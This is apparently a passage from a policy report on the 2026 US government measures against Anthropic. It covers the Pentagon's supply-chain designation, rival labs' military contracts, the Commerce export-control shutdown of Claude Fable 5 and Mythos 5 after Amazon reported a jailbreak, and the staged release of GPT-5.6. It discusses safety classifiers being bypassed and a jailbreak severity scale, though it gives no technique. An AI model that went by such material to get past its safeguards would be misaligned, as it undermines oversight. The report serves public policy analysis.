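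Davies issued a second, almost identical memo on 2 April that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) compared the two memos and found that the second left out the claim that Anthropic posed "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The Air Force did not issue its own order until 21 May. Meanwhile the military went on using Claude, including in the war with Iran, which began within hours of Hegseth's post. The Pentagon's order gave rivals about seven months to take over the work, whereas Italy's had taken ChatGPT away overnight.

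### How Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and Google read the ban

Microsoft's lawyers studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, said it would follow Trump's and Hegseth's direction and look to other suppliers of language models (O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). It expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single supplier for any part of its work.

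Lockheed depends on government contracts and could replace Claude cheaply, so it had no reason to test the limits of the order. Microsoft had more reason to, because it had invested $5 billion in Anthropic. Google also behaved as if the narrow reading were correct. In late April it was investing up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. Hegseth's original wording would have forbidden a military supplier from making that investment.

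Smaller firms had less legal help. Dozens of companies contacted Anthropic to ask what the order required, and some asked whether they could end their contracts. Even a company that wants to comply may struggle, because software firms build on one another's products, so a buyer may not know that an application relies on Claude. More customers therefore had a reason to reconsider using Claude than the order's narrow legal scope suggests.

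### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

On 23 February a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal" on classified work (*Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, 2026). Four days later, hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allowed "all lawful purposes", the standard that Anthropic had refused to accept without exceptions. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) nevertheless listed three prohibited uses of its technology: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and making high-stakes automated decisions, such as social-credit scoring. Two of these were exceptions that Anthropic had sought.

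OpenAI relied on engineering to enforce its limits. It would provide its models only through the cloud, so the Pentagon could not install them on a drone. It would run its own filters to block forbidden requests, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. OpenAI argued that this protected its limits better than Anthropic's contract had. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, as saying that Anthropic had supplied the military with versions of Claude whose safeguards it had reduced or removed, which left the usage policy as the main protection. Though Mulligan works for a competitor, her point is reasonable, because a filter can stop a request before anyone acts on the answer, whereas a contract helps only if the supplier learns of the breach.

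Critics focused on the contract. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, called the added restrictions "window dressing". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said the Pentagon "can, of course, change its own policies whenever it wants". OpenAI replied that the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen its restrictions.

The wording that OpenAI published only partly supports that reply. It gives a date, January 2023, for the Pentagon directive that requires testing of autonomous weapons, but no date for the rules that determine when its ban on independently directing such weapons applies. The ban covers "any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it would seem to shrink if the Pentagon stopped requiring human control. This became more likely when a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required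 the Pentagon to update the same directive within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

OpenAI revised the surveillance clause within days. Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* that Altman told staff the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Under the wording added on 2 March, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban expressly covers personal data that the government buys. The National Security Agency and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies cannot use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

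Purchased data had reportedly been one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's talks. Three days after excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon thus gave OpenAI roughly the protection Anthropic had wanted on that point. Because of the word "intentionally", the protection may not cover information about Americans that the military picks up while pursuing someone else, a gap that Senator Warren later asked the Pentagon about. Bullock called the amendment a significant improvement on surveillance but noted that it did not address autonomous weapons.

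Altman opposed the designation even though his company benefited from it. He called it "a very bad decision" and said he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. OpenAI also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic.

### xAI, Google and the agreements of 1 May

xAI had already signed. It accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work by 23 February, before the ultimatum to Amodei, and neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published any exceptions. So the threat against Anthropic, and not the exclusion itself, was the background to that deal. The Pentagon was also speeding up its talks with Google and OpenAI because it expected to need a replacement.

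Google took longer to reach a deal. In mid-April it was still asking for bans on domestic mass surveillance and on autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026). The deal it signed at the end of the month reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", though the parties agreed that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" those two purposes without appropriate human oversight and control. Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), and the government can ask Google to adjust its safety settings and filters. Google confirmed the deal, but these terms come from a report in The Information, a technology news site, which relied on an anonymous source.

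That wording is weaker than a prohibition, and it is unclear whether "without appropriate human oversight" qualifies the surveillance limit or only the one on weapons. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, criticised the terms as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026)). Google told Reuters, in a statement reprinted by ClearanceJobs, that access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". In February, however, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources.

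| Developer | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control of technical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms it asked for) | No mass domestic surveillance | No fully autonomous weapons | Anthropic, though OpenAI says its classified versions had reduced safeguards |
| OpenAI (as amended on 2 March) | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control | OpenAI runs its own filters, in the cloud only |
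| Google (as reported) | "Should not be used for" mass surveillance | "Should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | Government can ask for changes |
| xAI | No published limit | No published limit | Not published |

On 1 May the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI) and Reflection, a start-up developing open models. Oracle joined a few hours later, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported. Some of the eight supply computing infrastructure rather than models that compete with Anthropic's. The Pentagon said it would use their technology for "lawful operational use", according to DW.

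The Pentagon said it wanted a diverse supply, a sensible aim after its experience with Claude. Warren suspected another motive, citing a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. She asked whether any of the eight had received terms that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model. The Pentagon had not published any of the contracts when she wrote in July, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's March amendment applied to the May agreement.

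### Why competitors defended Anthropic

Employees of rival companies began supporting Anthropic before the exclusion. In the last week of February, OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits. They warned that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in", Fortune reported. Fortune also reported that more than 100 Google workers separately asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for similar limits on Gemini. After OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, Claude passed ChatGPT in Apple's download charts, a sign that some consumers also took Anthropic's side.

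These employees wanted to protect limits at their own companies as well as Anthropic's. If every lab refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have to accept the limits or go without a leading model. Once one lab allowed them, the others would risk losing the work by refusing. More than 580 Google employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work, but Google signed with the Pentagon the next day. In 2018 a staff revolt had made Google give up Project Maven, a military contract to analyse drone footage.

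Microsoft also had commercial reasons to help Anthropic. It asked the court to block the Pentagon's order temporarily and warned that a forced, immediate change of software could hamper troops, according to Intelligibberish's *Government Filing Calls Anthropic an 'Unacceptable Risk'* (2026). Microsoft had its $5 billion stake in Anthropic to protect, and as a military supplier it would have had to do some of the reconfiguring. The same article reports that nearly 150 retired judges and 22 former senior military officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Defence and technology leaders also opposed the designation in a letter to Congress, reproduced in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026).

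The precedent gave even a direct competitor a reason to criticise the designation. Before February, an AI company that rejected the Pentagon's terms risked losing a contract. Afterwards it also risked a label that could frighten its commercial customers. Altman said he had moved quickly partly to calm a conflict that threatened the whole industry, and he worried that the government might nationalise a lab or force one to deliver technology on its terms. OpenAI could criticise the designation and still take the contract, so it risked little by speaking out.

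Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School told Nolan that the companies should have gone further and "closed ranks" against the Pentagon, but had instead let the administration play them off against one another. But competitors who jointly refuse to sell except on agreed terms risk violating antitrust law. The companies also disagreed about method. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations" of what a contract could achieve, because the Pentagon would always have some freedom to interpret it.

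### Did the Pentagon reward rivals for dropping safety limits?

Critics say the Pentagon punished one company for a safety limit and rewarded another for dropping it. There is good evidence for the punishment. Anthropic had offered to help move the military to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have ended the relationship without designating the company a supply-chain risk. In February, an unnamed official told reporters that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price". The Pentagon says it objected to a vendor's control over operations, not to the limits themselves. Its amended deal with OpenAI partly supports this, because officials accepted written limits. But the deal also makes the designation harder to justify, because OpenAI kept the power to block requests with its own filters and the Pentagon did not call that a supply-chain risk.

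The claim that rivals were rewarded for giving up limits fits some companies better than others. OpenAI's surveillance clause ended up close to what Anthropic had sought, but its weapons clause is weaker because it depends on Pentagon policy. OpenAI argues that a model available only in the cloud cannot run a fully autonomous weapon. That seems right for a drone that loses its connection, but less so for a connected system that gets its targets from a remote model. The claim fits Google better, since it asked for bans but accepted a statement of what the system "should not" do. xAI accepted the Pentagon's standard outright, but it is not known to have insisted on any limits before that.

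Bargaining power may explain part of the difference between OpenAI's and Google's contract terms. When OpenAI asked for its amendment, the Pentagon had just expelled the only supplier already working on its classified networks. By late April it had two replacements and less need to make concessions to Google. Google's management may also have cared less about the wording. Because the contracts are secret, it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

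How much the rivals gained is also unknown. The Pentagon has not published the value of the May agreements, and OpenAI declined to tell Bloomberg whether it would take over Anthropic's work (*OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*). The rivals that signed also face a new risk, because NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon and other national security agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policies it sets out. OpenAI has said that it could terminate its contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, but it would now have to consider the effect on its other government contracts.

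## The export-control order on Anthropic's newest models, June 2026

Anthropic lost one important customer when the Pentagon excluded it, but the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 led the company to switch off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. Fable stayed off for eighteen days, while approved organisations could use Mythos again from 26 June. The order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to a client briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

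### One model in two versions

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release openly. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it first gave access to twelve American technology and financial companies so that they could repair their own systems before attackers found the same flaws. About 40 more software companies followed. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that the government then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, but that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. Trust still suffered, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing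 for emergency export controls even before Anthropic's next release.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to let the government test their most advanced models before release. The scheme was voluntary and, by design, required no licences, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026).

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The main ones were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

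### Amazon's warning and the shutdown

Within two days of the launch, Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy had mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and that officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

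At about 1 p.m. Washington time on Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not describe, according to a company source. Amodei joined three calls with officials, including Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and by 10 p.m. the company had switched both models off.

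A senior White House official told Politico that the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Someone close to the company replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the government had only set a deadline. These accounts could both be largely true, because the deadline expired at about 2:30 p.m. and the letter came almost three hours later, which left time for both an ultimatum and a long argument about it. Fable was still on sale when the letter arrived, so Amodei had not agreed to withdraw it.

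### How a licence letter to one company works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods and technologies American companies need a licence to export, usually by publishing a rule that covers a class of products. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells the company that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

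Lutnick's letter required a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The reference to foreign persons reflects the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Giving either model to an Indian engineer in Seattle on a work visa would therefore count as an export to India. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom might have helped repair the safeguard.

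Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. Asking people to declare their citizenship would not have worked, because many use Claude through other companies' software. A bank's software might send Fable requests from hundreds of employees, and Anthropic would see only the bank's account. With hours to comply, Anthropic could either switch the models off for everyone or repeatedly break the law.

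For Mythos 5, however, the government could have avoided a total shutdown. Anthropic already knew which organisations had the model, and Lutnick later restored access by listing approved organisations and exempting their foreign employees, which made nationality checks unnecessary. He could have done this on 12 June, at least for the partners officials still trusted.

Lawyers disagree about whether the letter was legal. The main question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, never leave Anthropic's servers, and users receive only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and has said that potential access to technology does not by itself "release" it. Commerce also cited a regulation about military-intelligence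 users in a group of countries that includes Russia and China, but its letter covered every country, including Britain and Canada.

The government can reasonably reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because outsiders can train a rival model on many of another model's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this with Claude. Rozenshtein adds that some answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. He found the government's authority at least plausible, unlike its authority for the Pentagon exclusion. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law covered it. A company called Legion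 Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

No other department had to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to review "is informed" letters, according to S&P Global (2026). Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of writing rules that apply to all of them.

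### When a competitor reports a safeguard failure

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, both resells Claude and competes with it. Amazon seems unlikely to have been trying to damage a rival. Its models are not among the market leaders, so few customers who lost Fable would have moved to them, and Amazon stood to lose resale fees and some of the value of its stake. Jassy had also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading lab's models, but the government's order covered only Anthropic's.

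Another company could have a worse motive. AI security experts generally agree that every current model's safeguards can be bypassed, so a competitor with good researchers can expect to find a jailbreak in a rival's new product within days of its launch, when a shutdown would hurt the rival most. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever a vulnerability surfaces, "regardless of who makes the claim". Nobody has named the five other companies that called officials, so it isn't known whether any of them sold a substitute for Fable.

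Ignoring competitors' reports would also be a mistake, because competitors have the skill, and often the access, to test a frontier model. The government should check a report before acting on it, including by running the same tests on other companies' models. A White House official told Politico that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Kessler said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. Neither said that the evaluation had included other companies' models.

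### The administration's case

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order on X the next day. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Sacks, the government then acted reluctantly and would lift the order once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He also argued that Fable was simply Mythos with guardrails, so a failed guardrail would give the public a tool that Anthropic had described as dangerous. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order if it had paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

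Anthropic denied that the problem was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests covered only the jailbreak's existing results, but the government was worried about what it might produce next. If the method could unlock Mythos's rarer skills, it would matter little that weaker models had matched the first few results. Anthropic says that it unlocked none of them. The outcome favours Anthropic's view, since the government allowed Fable back after a fairly modest fix. When the committee asked Kessler who had assessed the risk, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards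 and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Officials also raised concerns that no repair to Fable could have resolved. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said that the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. The letter gave no details of the threat, so the company couldn't tell which of these problems it had to solve. *American Government Takes Down Claude* (thezvi) argued that Anthropic could fix one jailbreak over a weekend, but that no developer could promise nobody would ever find another.

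An export control was also a strange tool for the stated problem, because it would have left an American criminal free to use the jailbreak while cutting off a British hospital from the model. Its advantage was that it took effect the same day.

Bad relations probably also played a part. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes an administration official as saying that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic a chance and now felt betrayed. Officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier over the foreign company with access to Mythos. Another source blamed Anthropic's failure to speak the administration's language and said that an "attitude fix" might be enough. Sacks and the White House insisted that the Pentagon dispute was irrelevant, but Defense Secretary Hegseth undermined that claim by celebrating the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic,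 though his department had not issued it. The evidence suggests that officials had a real security worry and were quicker to assume the worst because the model was Anthropic's.

### Whether OpenAI got easier treatment

Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The administration answered that other models had not reached Mythos's level, and that any future model that did would have to go through the government first.

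That claim was doubtful even in June. On 30 April, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to the earlier version of Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities. Anyone could use GPT-5.5. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still off, OpenAI released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant that refuses fewer security requests. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark* lists Mythos 5 at 83.8%.

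| Model | Who could use it | CyberGym score | Commerce restrictions in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | The public, with strong safeguards | Not listed | Licence needed for foreigners, 12 to 30 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted partners | 83.8% | The same, with approved organisations exempt from 26 June |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | 81.8% | None |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders | 85.6% | None |

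The gap on CyberGym is only 1.8 points, and the benchmark is weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. Mythos alarmed governments because it could find unknown flaws and combine them into complete attacks, and CyberGym measures neither skill. The Decoder's table has no Mythos 5 score for the harder tests, which involve writing working exploits and searching for new vulnerabilities.

How the two companies shared their models is a better basis for comparison. GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos 5 both went only to vetted users. OpenAI had arranged for governments and agencies in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the EU to use its cyber tools, while Anthropic could not legally let a Canadian use Mythos without a licence. OpenAI said in *Daybreak* (2026) that it had discussed the release with the US government and worked with CAISI on testing before launch, but Anthropic had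 also notified the government and submitted its model for testing. The remaining difference is the dispute over the telecoms company, which gave officials a specific reason to distrust Anthropic's list of partners.

Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* reported that neither the White House nor OpenAI would comment on the contrast. The treatment looks uneven for Mythos 5, and also for Fable unless the government had evidence it has not made public. OpenAI's advantage did not last long, because the government soon asked the company to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6.

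### Did Anthropic's warnings invite the order?

Some critics had little sympathy for Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, wrote that if a company describes its product "as a munition in every press release", a government will eventually believe it. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as adding that Anthropic "wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand". White House officials told Politico they had heard Amodei compare the dangers of the technology to a nuclear bomb, and were baffled when he wouldn't take the model down. Days before the order, Amodei had published an essay calling for the government to have power to block dangerous models.

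But Amodei had asked for decisions based on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism, and a private letter with a 90-minute deadline included neither. thezvi compared the critics' argument to telling people who had complained about a cold house that they couldn't object when someone burned it down. Adam Thierer, who usually opposes AI regulation, also called the order outrageous and urged others not to judge it by their feelings about Anthropic.

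Security experts objected in an open letter, which Fortune (2026) reported on 15 June. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic shared with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". She also argued that defenders need AI models to help them find and repair flaws, and could not keep up with attackers if that help were blocked.

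The critics are probably right on the narrower question of cause. The UK institute had rated GPT-5.5 as comparable to the earlier Mythos, but OpenAI promoted its model with less alarm and officials took no action against it. Other developers could conclude that frank warnings about a model are a legal risk. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress feared labs would become less open with the government. Officials would then know less about the next dangerous model.

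### What Anthropic agreed to

Commerce lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could, without a licence, give Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to organisations named in an annex. The annex named more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June the department removed the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day.

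Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions only a general commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Anthropic gave more detail when it announced Fable's return:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Users get an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.
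- It will give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

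Only the classifier dealt directly with the jailbreak. Anthropic said the other commitments combined new proposals with work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic had therefore given up little that it opposed, though it now had less freedom over when to release a model. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

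The export-control order had a precedent effect on Anthropic's rivals, and Kessler, the official in charge, described it himself. He told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in Trump's executive order. That process was still formally voluntary, but a developer that declined to take part now had reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received. The day after the export-control order, one person familiar with it had told Axios that it amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime".

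### A shared scale for safeguard failures

The two sides had spent the afternoon of 12 June arguing about whether a jailbreak was serious, without an agreed way to measure severity. On 30 June, Anthropic said it was drafting a severity measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It did not name OpenAI among them, but it invited other developers to join.

The draft that Anthropic published rates a jailbreak from 0, for information only, to 4, for critical. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. The rating adds up scores for four things:

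- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could learn the method

A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise a rating if they think the formula understates the danger, but they may not lower it.

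Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in software used across the internet. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have rated as serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's report would also rate 0, because other public models could do the same work. The scale Anthropic proposed would therefore have supported its side of the dispute it had just lost. The proposal is more credible because Amazon, which supplied the report, took part in it. Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is also sound in principle, because switching off one model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from another.

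But the scale makes one developer's rating depend on its competitors' releases. A serious jailbreak of Fable would be rated minor as soon as another company released a public model with the same abilities, even though attackers would then have more ways to do harm. The developer with the most capable model would tend to get the highest ratings, while those behind it could argue that the leader's model already offered the same abilities. A government that used the scale to decide when to intervene would therefore act most often against the leading company.

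## The limits spread to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June and July 2026

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its strongest model yet, to only about 20 companies because the White House had asked it to delay a wider release. On the same day the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations, so for a few days both labs' best models were under government limits. OpenAI had received no licence letter and could legally have refused. The administration called the process voluntary and pointed to an executive order President Trump had signed in early June.

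### The executive order of 2 June

The order originated in April, when Anthropic announced that it would hold back Mythos Preview, the first Mythos model. The announcement alarmed officials who had opposed this kind of oversight, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On his first day in office, Trump had rescinded President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety-test results with the government.

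Officials argued for weeks over how strict the new order should be. A draft would have asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Companies objected that this would slow their products, and the signed version allows 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it that day, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed it in private on 2 June, Roll Call (2026) reported.

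Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified set of tests for models' hacking abilities. The director of the NSA would then decide whether a model was capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but useful for designing a biological weapon would not qualify.

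The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and choose those partners with officials. The order sets no limit on the time between the partners' access and general release, so a developer that followed it could wait much longer than a month to release its model publicly.

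Under section 3(c), none of this may be read as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to the powers in section 3, so it did not stop the Commerce Department from using export-control law against Anthropic ten days later. Under section 5(c), the order also gives no one an enforceable right, so a company could not rely on the order in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned in June that the review window and the trusted-partner tier could "harden into de facto compliance expectations".

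### Approval "customer by customer"

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch, and Altman had held meetings at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to release the model in stages. It did not expect that the government would approve each customer or that the release would start with only about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

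The request came from the national cyber director's office and from the White House office that handles science and technology policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. The next day Altman wrote to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", The Information reported.

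OpenAI used milder words in public, writing in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared its partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent officials a list of names and they gave feedback. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI did not publicly disclose the companies' names or industries.

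In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that this kind of government process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. The company accepted the limits as the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

The limits covered all three versions of the model: Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. That is a weak reason for holding back Terra, which OpenAI described as competitive with GPT-5.5, which was already public. However, OpenAI's tests did show cyber gains in all three versions, so officials had some reason to examine them together. Even Sol fell below the "critical" level in OpenAI's own risk framework. It found bugs in Chromium and Firefox, along with the building blocks of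 an attack, but did not assemble a complete working exploit by itself.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran more tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI announced late on 7 July that it would open the model to everyone, and did so on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Fortune reported that Altman told CNBC there had been a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Bessent, and that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

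The delay also deprived OpenAI of a temporary advantage over Anthropic. A full launch on 26 June would have put GPT-5.6 on sale for five days while Claude Fable 5 was off the market. Instead, Fable returned on 1 July, eight days before the public could use GPT-5.6. While Fable was unavailable, its customers could switch to GPT-5.5, but only approved companies could use GPT-5.6, OpenAI's best model.

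Amazon's Bedrock cloud platform was one of the ways approved companies could access GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). Amazon therefore stood to earn fees from OpenAI's new model as well as from Claude, so its position as the company that reported Fable's flaw is a little more complicated than its stake in Anthropic suggests.

### The two cases compared

| | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
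|---|---|---|
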